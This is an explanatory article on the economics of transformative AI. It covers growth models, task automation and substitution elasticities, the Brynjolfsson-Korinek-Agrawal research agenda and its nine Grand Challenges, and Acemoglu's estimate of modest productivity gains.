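# Economists and Transformative AI: The Research Agendas Since 2023 and Their Reception

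## Background: concepts and chronology

The economics of transformative AI is the study of what would happen to growth, wages and the distribution of income if machines could do most or all of the work people do now. It belongs mainly to growth theory, the part of economics that explains why output per person rises over decades. Since 2023 a group of economists, including Erik Brynjolfsson at Stanford, Anton Korinek at the University of Virginia, Ajay Agrawal at the University of Toronto and Philip Trammell, has urged the profession to work on the subject before the technology arrives. Other economists expect small or gradual effects, and some critics find the agenda too conventional. Much of the disagreement is about a few parameters in models that predate ChatGPT.

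### Transformative AI and AGI

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and faster. The definition derives from a 2016 post by Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The entry *Transformative AI* on the forum LessWrong explains that TAI is defined by its effects on the world, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its abilities. AGI is AI that can do every task humans can. Some authors restrict the definition to cognitive tasks, which excludes physical work such as plumbing and most of nursing.

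AGI and transformative AI (TAI) could each arrive without the other. A system that automated scientific research but failed at everything else might well transform the economy without being AGI, while AGI that cost more to run than the workers it replaced would not change the economy much. Forecasts of AGI are therefore mostly about engineering, but forecasts of TAI also depend on prices, adoption and law, which economists can help assess.

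People use the term more loosely than this. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) complained in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* that its use was ambiguous, and it still is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reserves it for AI that does every economically valuable task better than humans, which is close to what others mean by AGI. The investor Vinod Khosla has proposed a threshold of 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, find such thresholds problematic because machines have probably taken over more than 80 percent of the work people did in 1800, and people moved on to other tasks.

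Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal later gave their own definition in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025). As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports, it counts AI as transformative when AI raises growth in total factor productivity (TFP) to at least three to five times its historical average. TFP, which economists already track, is output per unit of all inputs combined. Its growth is the part of output growth that more labor and capital do not explain. If output grows by 3 percent in a year and combined inputs by 2 percent, TFP grows by about 1 percent. If the historical average were 1 percent, TFP growth would have to reach at least 3 to 5 percent a year.

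### Tasks, and how well one replaces another

Most of the models are task-based, meaning that output is made from many tasks, each done by labor or by machines, whichever is cheaper. A hospital, for example, needs scans read, patients moved, bills sent and diagnoses explained. Automation means that machines take over another task, and full automation is reached when they can do every task used in production. Machines here include compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, which these models treat as a kind of capital.

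A bottleneck is a task or input that limits total output because nobody can expand it quickly. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, describes economic history in these terms. Land was the bottleneck in farming societies, and population grew until the land could feed no more people. Industrialization made capital easy to accumulate, labor became the scarce input, and living standards in advanced economies rose about twentyfold. Korinek expects another such shift because AI would make labor reproducible too.

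How much a bottleneck limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input or task can replace another. Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks, one done by machines and one by people, and that output and the amount of each task all start at one unit. If the elasticity is 0.5, output equals 2 divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the two task amounts. If machines then do a hundred times as much while people do the same amount as before, output rises to 2 / (1/100 + 1), or about 1.98. Even a millionfold increase in machine work would leave output just below 2, which it can never exceed.

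With an elasticity of 2, output is the square of the average of the two square roots. The same hundredfold increase gives an average of (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5 and an output of about 30. A ten-thousandfold increase gives about 2,550, and output has no ceiling. With an elasticity of 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case), the hundredfold increase multiplies output by ten.

*The Economics of p(doom)* states the general result for capital and labor. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 1 or below, accumulating capital cannot sustain long-run growth unless technology also makes labor more productive. Above 1 it can, though the threshold may be somewhat higher than 1, depending on the other parameters.

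In a task-based model, the elasticity measures how well the output of one task makes up for a shortage of another. When it is low, reading more scans does not make up for patients who have not been moved. A low elasticity does not mean that machines are poor at human work, because within an automated task the machine replaces the worker completely. If machines also learned the second task in the example, the ceiling of 2 would disappear, even at an elasticity of 0.5.

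### The labor share and the Kaldor facts

The labor share is the fraction of national income paid to workers. In the two-task economy it starts at one half. If each task earns what an extra unit of it adds to output, the hundredfold increase in machine work raises the labor share to 99 percent with an elasticity of 0.5 and lowers it to 9 percent with an elasticity of 2. Machine work becomes cheaper in both cases, but whether total spending on it falls or rises depends on how far buyers can use it in place of human work.

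Wages can rise even as the labor share falls. In the case where workers end up with 9 percent, their income rises from 0.5 to 2.75 because output grows thirtyfold.

For most of the twentieth century, the growth rate and the labor share changed little. Nicholas Kaldor listed both regularities in 1961, and economists call them the Kaldor facts. They are approximate, and the labor share in particular has drifted, but they are surprising enough to need explaining, since machines kept taking over tasks throughout the period. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2020) use them to define transformative AI in another way, as AI that breaks one or both regularities.

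### What existed before 2023

The task-based literature builds on Joseph Zeira's 1998 model. In it, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, and the share of tasks that machines perform equals capital's share of income. Technical progress raises output, and some of the extra output is invested in new machines, which raise output again. This feedback is stronger when machines can do more tasks. Long-run growth in output per worker equals the rate of technical progress divided by one minus the automated share. With technical progress of 1 percent a year, growth is 1.5 percent when machines do a third of the tasks and 2 percent when they do half.

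This account of industrialization contradicts the Kaldor facts, because it implies that two centuries of automation should have raised both growth and the capital share. In 2016, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggested one way to resolve this, which is that new tasks for people might appear as fast as machines take over the old ones.

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes the best-known series of working papers (papers circulated before journal publication) in economics. It held its first conference on the economics of AI in 2017, where the psychologist Daniel Kahneman said he saw very little people can do that computers would not eventually do. The 2019 volume that followed, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda*, was more modest. In the introduction to its successor, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe the 2019 volume as focused mainly on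 narrow AI, meaning systems that excel at specific tasks.

One chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019), went much further and first set out how the same process of automation could produce either ordinary or explosive growth. It changes Zeira's model only by setting the elasticity of substitution between goods below 1. Two opposing forces then act on capital's share of income. Each newly automated good raises the share, but as capital accumulates, automated goods become cheaper and people spend a smaller part of their income on them, which lowers it. William Baumol had described this second force in 1967 as a "cost disease", in which the sectors that are hard to improve take up a growing part of the economy.

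In one of the chapter's simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The automated share of tasks approaches 100 percent and growth settles at a steady rate, but capital's share of income levels off at about a third. Workers earn the other two thirds by doing a shrinking set of essential tasks. The chapter does not offer that figure as a forecast, and I would not use it as one. The result requires automation to be the only form of technical progress, and if automation is fast enough relative to investment, capital eventually receives all income. The simulation does show that near-complete automation is compatible with a substantial labor share.

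The chapter then turns to research, building on semi-endogenous growth, a theory that co-author Charles Jones published in 1995. In this theory, new ideas get harder to find as ideas accumulate, so lasting growth needs ever more research input. Suppose that each doubling of the technology level quadruples the research effort needed for a given rate of progress. Then a research workforce growing at 2 percent a year sustains technical progress of 1 percent a year, and if the workforce stops growing, the rate of progress falls toward zero. Automation offers a way around this limit. As machines take over research tasks one by one, a fixed number of scientists can concentrate on the tasks that remain, so effective research input keeps growing.

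Explosive growth is growth whose rate keeps rising. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. Fully automating goods production is enough to cause one if technology keeps improving. Machines then build machines, and each improvement raises the rate at which they multiply. If a fifth of output goes into new capital, 5 percent of the capital stock wears out each year, and technology improves by 1 percent a year, output grows by 2 percent a year when a unit of capital yields 0.3 units of output and by 8 percent when it yields 0.6. Output per unit of capital takes about 70 years to double at that pace of improvement, so a Type I explosion can be quite slow.

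In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. This can happen when machines replace all the people in research. More ideas raise output, higher output funds more research machines, and those machines produce ideas even faster. No real economy can reach infinite output, so the sensible interpretation is that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it.

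Whether growth explodes again depends on the elasticity. Below 1, growth explodes only if machines can do every task, because any tasks left to humans hold back the rest. At exactly 1, automating half the tasks in production and half in research can be enough if new ideas raise output strongly. If the elasticity in research is above 1, capital accumulation alone makes growth explode, even without automation. The chapter gives this as one reason for treating values below 1 as the natural case.

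Two economists later evaluated the chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* for The Unjournal, which publishes open reviews of research. Trammell thought it the best economics paper yet on its subject, but complained that it played down its most radical implication, that fully automating both goods production and research always leads to a Type II explosion. He also found an error in one of the singularity proofs, which the authors have since corrected. Seth Benzell objected to the assumption that people save a constant fraction of income. If the young save out of their wages and automation cuts those wages, investment can fall far enough to leave later generations poorer. The chapter's model rules out by construction any case in which automation shrinks the economy.

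Research on the subject continued outside the main journals over the next few years. Trammell and Korinek circulated the first version of their survey from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute in 2020. According to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Tom Davidson defined explosive growth in 2021 as growth in gross world product of more than 30 percent a year. At that rate output doubles in under three years, compared with 23 years at 3 percent growth.

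### Chronology, October 2023 to November 2026

Korinek's research summary gives dates for most of the early papers, and *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) places several of the later ones in the chronology.

- **October 2023:** Trammell and Korinek (2023), *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, NBER working paper.
- **December 2023:** Korinek, *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, in the magazine of the International Monetary Fund.
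- **March 2024:** Korinek and Donghyun Suh, *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, NBER working paper.
- **March 2024:** Workshop on the economics of transformative AI at Asilomar, California.
- **September 2024:** Korinek, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, NBER working paper.
- **November 2024:** First draft of the research agenda by Brynjolfsson and colleagues.
- **November 2024:** US National Academies report, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*.
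- **March 2025:** *The Economics of p(doom)*.
- **September 2025:** The research agenda by Brynjolfsson and colleagues as an NBER working paper.
- **18–19 September 2025:** NBER's *Economics of Transformative AI Workshop, Fall 2025*, at Stanford.
- **11 December 2025:** Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) event for the second volume of the *Digitalist Papers*, on transformative AI.
- **2026:** Jones on explosive and bottleneck-limited futures; Davidson on automated AI research.
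- **2026:** Trammell and Korinek's survey in the *Annual Review of Economics*.
- **13 July 2026:** Public statement, *We Must Act Now*, released through the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.
- **12 August 2026:** Revised version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, on AI and young workers' employment.
- **4 September 2026:** NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the volume from the Stanford workshop.
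- **21 October 2026:** The research agenda in *Communications of the ACM*, a computer science magazine.
- **9 November 2026:** Stanford Digital Economy Lab interview on TaskNet, a new taxonomy of work.

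## The case for studying transformative AI before it arrives

Economists usually study a technology after it has spread, when they can look up what happened to prices, wages and output. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal think waiting that long would be harmful with TAI. In the 2025 agenda, which Wladawsky-Berger quotes at length, they write that institutions, skills and economic models are "struggling to keep pace" with AI. They think the greatest risks and opportunities of the coming decade lie in that gap.

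Part of the argument is that AI may advance faster than institutions and economists can adapt. In a 2024 essay for the *NBER Reporter*, Korinek noted that the compute used to train leading systems had grown about fourfold a year for 15 years, while better algorithms made each unit of compute about two and a half times as effective every year. Together these amount to a tenfold annual increase in effective compute, or a hundred-thousandfold increase in five years. Ten times as much of this input does not make a system ten times as useful. But tax codes and school curricula take decades to change, and training an economist takes about five years.

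Economic research is slow too. The agenda took nearly two years to go from first draft to magazine article. Economists who waited until TAI was visible in the national accounts would probably publish after governments had made the main decisions.

The rest of the argument is about stakes. In their introduction to the NBER volume, Agrawal and colleagues call TAI a "non-zero probability scenario" that deserves rigorous analysis because so much would change. A non-zero probability alone is a poor reason to study anything, since an asteroid strike next year has one too, so it is better to put rough numbers on the claim. In an economy of $30 trillion, about the size of the American one, policy improvements worth 0.1 percent of one year's output would be worth $30 billion. If there were a 10 percent chance that TAI would arrive before anyone would otherwise have studied it, and early research would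 produce those improvements in that case, the research would be worth $3 billion on average, enough to fund many economists. At a probability of 1 percent, it would still be worth $300 million.

The 0.1 percent is the doubtful number in this calculation, because it depends on advance research being roughly right about the technology and on somebody using it. Relying confidently on a model of the wrong technology could make policy worse.

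AI tools are making economists more productive, and Korinek concedes in his essay that some inquiries might be best postponed until the tools improve. He even suspects that economists have only "a handful of research projects left" before machines write better papers than they do. If so, economists can leave the economics of the distant future to the machines, but work that could influence how companies build and introduce TAI cannot wait. Korinek puts alignment (getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values) among the highest priorities.

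### When intelligence stops being scarce

The arguments so far would apply to any fast-moving technology with large effects. Korinek adds one specific to AI, based on his expectation that AI and robots could make labor reproducible and so end the scarcity that has pushed wages up since industrialization.

Korinek argues that only relative prices matter, disputing technologists' frequent conclusion that everything will become cheap. Computers and robots can multiply, so they and any human labor that competes with them become cheaper relative to other things. Land, raw materials and perhaps energy cannot multiply in the same way, so food and housing may become relatively expensive. Suppose a worker earns 100 a day and spends 40 on rent, 5 on software and 55 on everything else. If software falls to a tenth of its old price while rent doubles, the same purchases cost 135.5, and the worker is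 much poorer despite far better technology.

Labor is also most people's main source of income and the main use of their time, which is why an agenda about production extends to taxation, political stability and the meaning of work. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, separately lists eight policy problems. Education, intellectual property and the environment are on that list but don't have their own headings in the joint agenda.

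The argument depends on robots as well as software. Mental work could become reproducible well before physical work does. In that case, the labor of electricians and nurses would remain scarce, and their wages could rise a good deal.

### The productivity threshold and its indicators

The agenda defines TAI as AI that raises total factor productivity (TFP) growth to at least three to five times its historical average, a high but plausible threshold. TFP doubles in about 70 years at 1 percent annual growth, 23 years at 3 percent, and 14 years at 5 percent. An economist could think TAI in this sense quite possible and still dismiss the 30 percent annual growth that Davidson called explosive. Wladawsky-Berger reports that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal give three ways TAI might come about. AI might lead to radically new goods or production processes, make mental labor abundant relative to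 other inputs, or create new kinds of economic organization.

By the agenda's definition, an economy could have machines doing all the work and still not have experienced TAI. In the slow "Type I" explosion from the background section, machines build more machines and output growth eventually reaches 8 percent a year, yet technology never improves by more than 1 percent a year. Almost all of the growth comes from accumulating capital, which TFP leaves out by design, so the economy never meets the threshold.

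Official statistics may also miss some of the gains. According to Agrawal and colleagues, Coyle and Poquiz show in the NBER volume that GDP leaves out much of the value of free digital goods and of better personalized services. Measured TFP omits the same value because economists calculate it from the same output figures.

For both reasons it makes sense to watch several indicators, and one of the agenda's questions is how economists could detect the early signs of a growth explosion. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly *Tracking the economic singularity* builds on tests that William Nordhaus proposed. It follows growth in output and labor productivity, and adds interest rates and a measure of capital's share of spending.

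Interest rates could rise before growth does. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. In the simplest textbook version, the real interest rate equals people's impatience plus expected consumption growth. With impatience of 1 percent, the rate is 3 percent when people expect growth of 2 percent, and 11 percent when they expect growth of 10 percent.

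The capital measure traces spending back through the supply chain to find how much goes to owners of capital. Suppose that of each dollar spent on bread, 50 cents go to the baker's employees, 20 cents to the owner of the ovens and 30 cents to the flour mill. If 60 percent of the price of flour ultimately goes to owners of capital, they receive 18 cents through the mill and 20 cents through the ovens, so capital's share of spending on bread is 38 percent. A sustained rise in such shares would reveal the machine-produced growth that the TFP threshold misses.

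### The nine Grand Challenges

Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal group their questions under nine "Grand Challenges". The Japanese economics blogger himaginary (2025) reproduces all 21 questions in *転換的なAIの経済学のための研究計画*. The list below paraphrases the main question under each heading.

| Challenge | Main question |
|---|---|
| Economic growth | What would still hold growth back? |
| Invention, discovery and innovation | Which fields would advance most, and how fast? |
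| Income distribution | Would TAI widen or narrow inequality? |
| Concentration of decision-making and power | Could a few companies or countries end up in control? |
| Geoeconomics | How would trade, security and relations between states change? |
| Information, communication and knowledge | Would people be better informed or more misled? |
| AI safety and alignment | How should society weigh the benefits against catastrophic risks? |
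| Meaning and well-being | How would people keep a sense of worth without economic need? |
| Transition dynamics | How can societies adjust when AI changes faster than everything around it? |

The NBER volume contains sixteen chapters on these subjects. Benjamin Jones writes on bottlenecks in research, and Charles Jones on how much to spend on reducing existential risk. Five other chapters illustrate what the agenda has produced so far.

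#### Taxation

Inequality is partly a problem of public finance, because governments pay for pensions and safety nets largely by taxing wages. A 30 percent tax on wages raises 18 percent of national income when the labor share is 60 percent, but only 3 percent when the labor share is 10 percent. Korinek and Lee Lockwood, whose chapter Agrawal and colleagues summarize, describe a two-stage response. Governments first shift from taxing labor to taxing consumption, which people pay whether they live on wages or dividends. Later they tax autonomous AI systems directly.

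In Korinek and Lockwood's formula, the best tax rate on AI depends on how patient people are and not on how productive the AI is. A standard savings problem shows how this can happen. Suppose AI systems reinvest everything the government leaves them, and each doubling of people's consumption adds the same amount to their well-being. If people discount the future at 3 percent a year, the government should take 3 percent of the AI capital every year. The rest grows by 7 percent a year if AI earns 10 percent, and by 27 percent if it earns 30 percent. A higher return is a reason to leave more capital to grow, but it also means people will be richer later and will need the money less. Under the assumption about well-being, these two effects cancel exactly.

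A government can only tax the AI systems within its reach, however, and many countries will buy their AI from abroad.

#### Market power and imported AI

In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) model a country in that position. AI is an imported input, and firms in two sectors decide whether to adopt it. The seller can charge for each use, which raises adopting firms' costs, and for access, which keeps some firms out of the market and leaves consumers with less variety.

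The price an AI provider can charge depends on what displaced workers can earn elsewhere. An insurer that pays clerks $25 an hour would pay an AI provider up to about $25 for the same work. But if laid-off clerks could find only warehouse jobs at $18, they would offer to come back for little more than that, and the provider would have to charge less to keep the insurer's business. Athey and Scott Morton call this limit the adoption frontier and show that a monopolist typically sets its prices there.

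The result can be a "double harm" to displaced workers. Cheap AI first lowers their real wages. If the provider later uses its market power to raise the price, they can lose again, because the goods they buy become more expensive while firms may still have no reason to rehire them. Capping only one of the two fees does not help much, since the provider makes up the difference with the other. Regulating both can raise national welfare if other policies help displaced workers find productive jobs.

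These harms are possible in a model, but the model does not estimate their size. The first could occur even with competition, while the second requires a seller with market power. The agenda leaves open whether there will be such a seller, since cheap models that perform almost as well as the best could keep prices down.

#### Central planning

Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because the necessary knowledge is dispersed among millions of people. A shop manager, for example, knows which supplier is unreliable and which customers will wait, but cannot easily put all of this in a report. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that powerful AI weakens Hayek's case because it can turn such tacit knowledge into records that headquarters can use without the manager, and because it lets headquarters process far more information than before.

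Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and local managers with less autonomy. They add that centralized economic power can lead to centralized political power. The manager in the example would also have less reason to learn the business, because headquarters could take over whatever he learned. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the chapter, Goldfarb agrees that the model appropriately highlights this possibility.

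Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find the early evidence largely consistent with their predictions. This is a weak test, since American industries were becoming more concentrated long before anyone used a language model. A chapter by Shahidi and colleagues in the same volume suggests the opposite effect. It starts from Ronald Coase's idea that firms exist because dealing with outsiders is costly. As Agrawal and colleagues summarize the chapter, the traditional boundaries of firms dissolve if AI agents can find partners and write contracts almost for free. The net effect depends on whether AI lowers the cost of managing people inside a firm more than the cost of trading with people outside it, and theory alone cannot settle that.

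#### Information

Joseph Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet's chapter extends a paradox that Stiglitz published with Sanford Grossman in 1980. If market prices reflected all information perfectly, nobody could profit from gathering it, so there would be no information for prices to reflect. AI could similarly weaken the incentive to do journalism and research. Suppose an investigation costs $10,000 and 5,000 readers pay $3 each for the result. If an AI assistant passes on the findings for free and two thirds of the readers stop paying, revenue falls to $5,000 and the newspaper stops investigating, which leaves the assistant with no new findings to pass on. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet call the extreme case "informational collapse" and warn that misinformation is becoming cheaper to produce and harder to detect.

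In the 1980 model, prices stay just noisy enough for some people to profit from research, so the paradox does not end in collapse. The outcome with AI probably also depends on how completely AI passes information on and whether AI companies pay the people who produce that information.

#### Meaning

Betsey Stevenson, a former chief economist of the US Department of Labor, divides the change into three phases. Jobs change first, then the structure of the economy, and finally people's idea of what life is for. She cites housework as a precedent because women found purpose beyond running a household when appliances took over much of the work, and she expects people could again turn to care, creativity and connection. A press release for a companion essay, Project Liberty's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases “The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2”*, adds trust and social cohesion to her list of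 concerns.

The precedent of women leaving housework is less reassuring than it looks, because many of them took paid jobs that gave them both an income and a purpose, and TAI might remove that option.

Korinek analyzes the problem in more conventional terms. If people simply enjoy working, the government need not intervene, because those who enjoy it enough can carry on for low pay or none. There is a case for encouraging work if it also benefits others, for example by keeping communities together, or if people underestimate how much it benefits them. Even then, Korinek thinks creating other institutions to provide the same benefits may be more efficient.

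### Methods

At the 2025 conference behind the volume, Brynjolfsson told the authors to "suspend disbelief", assume that a technology like Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center" already existed, and work out the consequences for their own field. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses the phrase for millions of systems that match the brightest people in nearly every intellectual field and work 10 to 100 times faster. This method lets economists analyze the consequences of such a technology without predicting when it will arrive. It cannot establish how likely the assumption is, and the two chapters on firms show that economists who accept it can still reach very different conclusions.

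Korinek prefers to compare several scenarios. With Donghyun Suh, he modeled one future in which automation continues at its past pace and two in which TAI arrives in 5 or 20 years. Wages rise steadily in the first, while in the TAI scenarios output grows more than tenfold and wages collapse. Policymakers can then look for measures that work tolerably well in all three. One example would be unemployment insurance that expands automatically when many people lose their jobs, since the expansion costs little if that never happens.

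Some of the work needs no assumptions about future AI. Manning and Aguirre combined data on how exposed American workers are to AI with an index of how well they could adapt to losing their jobs. Exposure and capacity to adapt tend to rise together, so many of the most exposed workers are also well placed to adapt. But Agrawal and colleagues report that 7.2 million workers, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, are highly exposed and have a low capacity to adapt. These findings are directly relevant to the ninth challenge, and governments could use them now.

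Korinek also wants economists to use AI in their own research. In 2024 he was already recommending language models for reviewing literature, writing code, helping with derivations and simulating experimental subjects. As papers become easier to produce, he expects that judging them will become the bottleneck, and he worries that economists who all use the same tools will approach problems the same way.

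### How far the case rests on company forecasts

Forecasts by company leaders are prominent in this literature. Agrawal and colleagues begin their introduction with the AI laboratories' prediction that AI could match human abilities within a decade. In his 2024 essay, Korinek cites Sam Altman of OpenAI, who expected superintelligence "within a few thousand days", and Amodei, who expected TAI by 2027 or sooner. Both raise money from investors who find such forecasts plausible. Korinek also cites the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who runs no AI company and considered TAI possible before 2030.

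The economists also have ties to the industry. Cole (2026) reports in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* that Korinek now leads research at Anthropic. According to disclosure statements published by the NBER, Agrawal owns shares in technology companies and sits on two corporate boards, and industry partly funds Brynjolfsson's lab. Microsoft helps fund the NBER program behind the volume. These ties don't make the models wrong, but they are a reason to ask whether the case holds without the forecasts.

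Amodei's date has almost arrived, but as of July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw no decisive evidence of an economic transformation in its tracker. He could still be right, because he was predicting what AI would be able to do and the tracker measures what has happened to the economy. Still, the finding suggests that economists should not take such dates as forecasts of growth.

If the company leaders are wrong by a decade, the benefit arrives ten years later. At a discount rate of 3 percent, it is then worth about three quarters as much today, so the $3 billion in the earlier example becomes $2.2 billion. But a later arrival also makes academic research more likely to help, because a five-year project that starts now would finish too late for TAI in 2028 but in good time for TAI in 2038. A delay does weaken the case for doing everything at once, because economists would have time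 to wait for better data and tools.

If the company leaders are wrong about the kind of technology, that would matter more than if they are wrong about the date. Authors who assume a country of geniuses accept Amodei's description of AI, though not necessarily his date. If AI instead remains brilliant at some tasks and unreliable at others for decades, Korinek and Lockwood's tax on autonomous AI systems and the last of Stevenson's phases would have little application. Athey and Scott Morton's model requires only that AI displace some workers and that its provider have market power. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's argument requires only that AI pass on other people's findings without paying for them, which chatbots already do.

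## The case for small or gradual effects

Some economists accept that AI is impressive but still expect it to add little to growth in the next decade. A technology raises output only where people use it, and only by as much as it saves them there, so even a very capable AI would have a small total effect if it reached few tasks and saved a moderate amount on each. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, quantified this argument in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in April 2024 and published in *Economic Policy* in 2025.

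### Acemoglu's calculation

The paper uses Hulten's theorem, a standard result in growth accounting. If a task accounts for 10 percent of the economy's costs and becomes 20 percent cheaper, total costs fall by 2 percent, and the economy can produce about 2 percent more with the same labor and capital. The gain in total factor productivity (TFP) is therefore the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

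Acemoglu splits each of these factors in two and takes most of the numbers from other studies, which Aghion and Bunel (2024) go through one by one in *AI and Growth*. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues estimated that language models could greatly speed up tasks worth about 20 percent of GDP. Maja Svanberg and colleagues studied computer vision and found that AI was cheap enough to be worth using in only 23 percent of the tasks it could do. Multiplying the two percentages gives 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks.

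For the saving, Acemoglu averages two studies in which AI made customer service staff 14 percent more productive and analysts 40 percent more productive, which gives 27 percent. AI saves labor but not office space or equipment. Labor makes up 53.5 percent of the cost of exposed tasks, so the total cost of an affected task falls by 14.4 percent. The whole calculation is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066,

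or a TFP gain of about 0.66 percent over ten years.

In an economy of $30 trillion, the tasks affected by AI cost $1.38 trillion. About $740 billion of that is pay, of which AI saves $200 billion. That is roughly $600 a year for every American, but TFP growth of 1 percent a year produces the same gain in eight months. GDP would rise somewhat more than TFP, because firms also invest more when productivity improves.

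Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent could be too high, because the early studies cover tasks that are easy to learn. In customer support, success is easy to measure by whether the customer's problem was solved, so an AI system can learn from thousands of successful answers. In hard tasks, such as deciding which product a struggling company should drop, the right choice depends on context and nobody has an objective measure of success. Allowing for smaller savings on hard tasks lowers the estimate to 0.53 percent. This is equivalent to cutting the average saving from 27 to about 22 percent, which would happen if a quarter of the affected tasks were hard and AI saved only a fifth as much on them as on easy ones.

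Other texts give slightly different figures. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post on the first version of the paper, quotes 0.71 and 0.55 percent. The formula gives 0.71 if the labor share is 57 percent. The post also warns against mistaking 0.71 percent over ten years for 0.71 percentage points a year, which it calls a plausible estimate.

The elasticity of substitution, which made a large difference in the background section, matters little when AI's effects are small. In the same economy with two equal tasks, if AI cuts the cost of one task by 27 percent, the same resources produce 37 percent more of it. Total output then rises by 16 percent if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 18 percent if it is 2. With a hundredfold increase instead, total output rose to about 2 times its original level at the lower elasticity and 30 times at the higher one. Hulten's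 theorem is therefore reliable when the changes are small, but economists need other evidence to know whether the changes will be small.

Much better performance on the same tasks would not change the result much either. If AI did all the labor in the affected 4.6 percent of tasks for free, and demand for those tasks did not rise, the gain would still be only 2.5 percent. Anyone who expects a much larger effect within ten years usually has to believe that AI will spread to far more of the economy in that time, and the history of earlier technologies gives reason to doubt this.

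### Why new technologies spread slowly

Early twentieth-century factories drove their machines from a central line shaft, which forced owners to place similar machines side by side. At first, owners who installed a dynamo kept the shaft and the layout. Aghion and Bunel, following the economic historian Paul David, explain that the gains began only in the 1910s, when small electric motors let owners place each machine where the work required it. This made the assembly line possible, about thirty years after the dynamo was invented.

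Computers followed a similar course. In 1987, Robert Solow joked that one could see them everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) recounts how American output per hour eventually grew by about 3 percent a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, before the boom faded. Frey doubts that AI will match even that boom.

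Much of the delay came from the organizations using the machines. A law firm that can draft contracts in minutes with AI still has to decide who checks them, who is liable for mistakes, and what to charge now that it bills for fewer hours. Regulation can slow adoption further. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that regulation could reduce Europe's productivity gains from AI by more than 30 percent.

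Acemoglu adds the example of speech recognition in *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, a July 2026 essay. Dragon NaturallySpeaking reached 95 percent accuracy in 1997, but consumers got almost no benefit from it for the next twenty years. He blames corporate takeovers, a poor choice of market and incompatible software. This example is less clear than the electricity example, because 95 percent accuracy still means one wrong word in twenty. Users may have been waiting for something better, in which case progress in the technology itself would have shortened the delay.

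The more slowly a technology spreads, the less it adds to annual growth. A technology that eventually raises productivity by 15 percent adds about 1.4 percent a year if it spreads over ten years, but less than 0.5 percent a year if it takes thirty. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines Acemoglu's framework with an adoption timeline based on technologies such as the commercial web and cloud computing. It projects a productivity gain of 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075, so more than half of the gain comes after 2035.

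This history supports gradual effects better than it supports small ones. The gains from electricity finally came in the 1920s, when annual productivity growth in Europe was 1.3 percentage points higher than before the First World War. The American digital boom added 0.8 points to annual growth. Both increases are more than ten times Acemoglu's estimate for AI of less than 0.07 points a year, though both booms ended within about a decade.

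Aghion and Bunel also use the thirty-year delay to argue that the gains from AI are near, counting from the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent. But counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put the gains in the 2050s, so the analogy is little help in predicting when they will arrive. AI could well spread faster than electricity did because it runs on computers and networks that firms already have.

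### Which assumption carries the result

The main objection to Acemoglu's estimate is that it is based on AI staying near its 2023 abilities. The economist Tom Cunningham raises this objection in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025), complaining that Acemoglu, like Aghion and Bunel, effectively assumes AI will not improve. The 23 percent figure also depends on the cost of using AI staying fixed for a decade.

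Aghion and Bunel use the same formula with larger inputs and get 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. The MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, shows the two sets of assumptions side by side. The last column below shows Acemoglu's 0.66 percent recalculated with only one input changed.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year gain if only this input changes |
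|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Labor cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labor share in exposed tasks | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| All four inputs | | | 6.8% |

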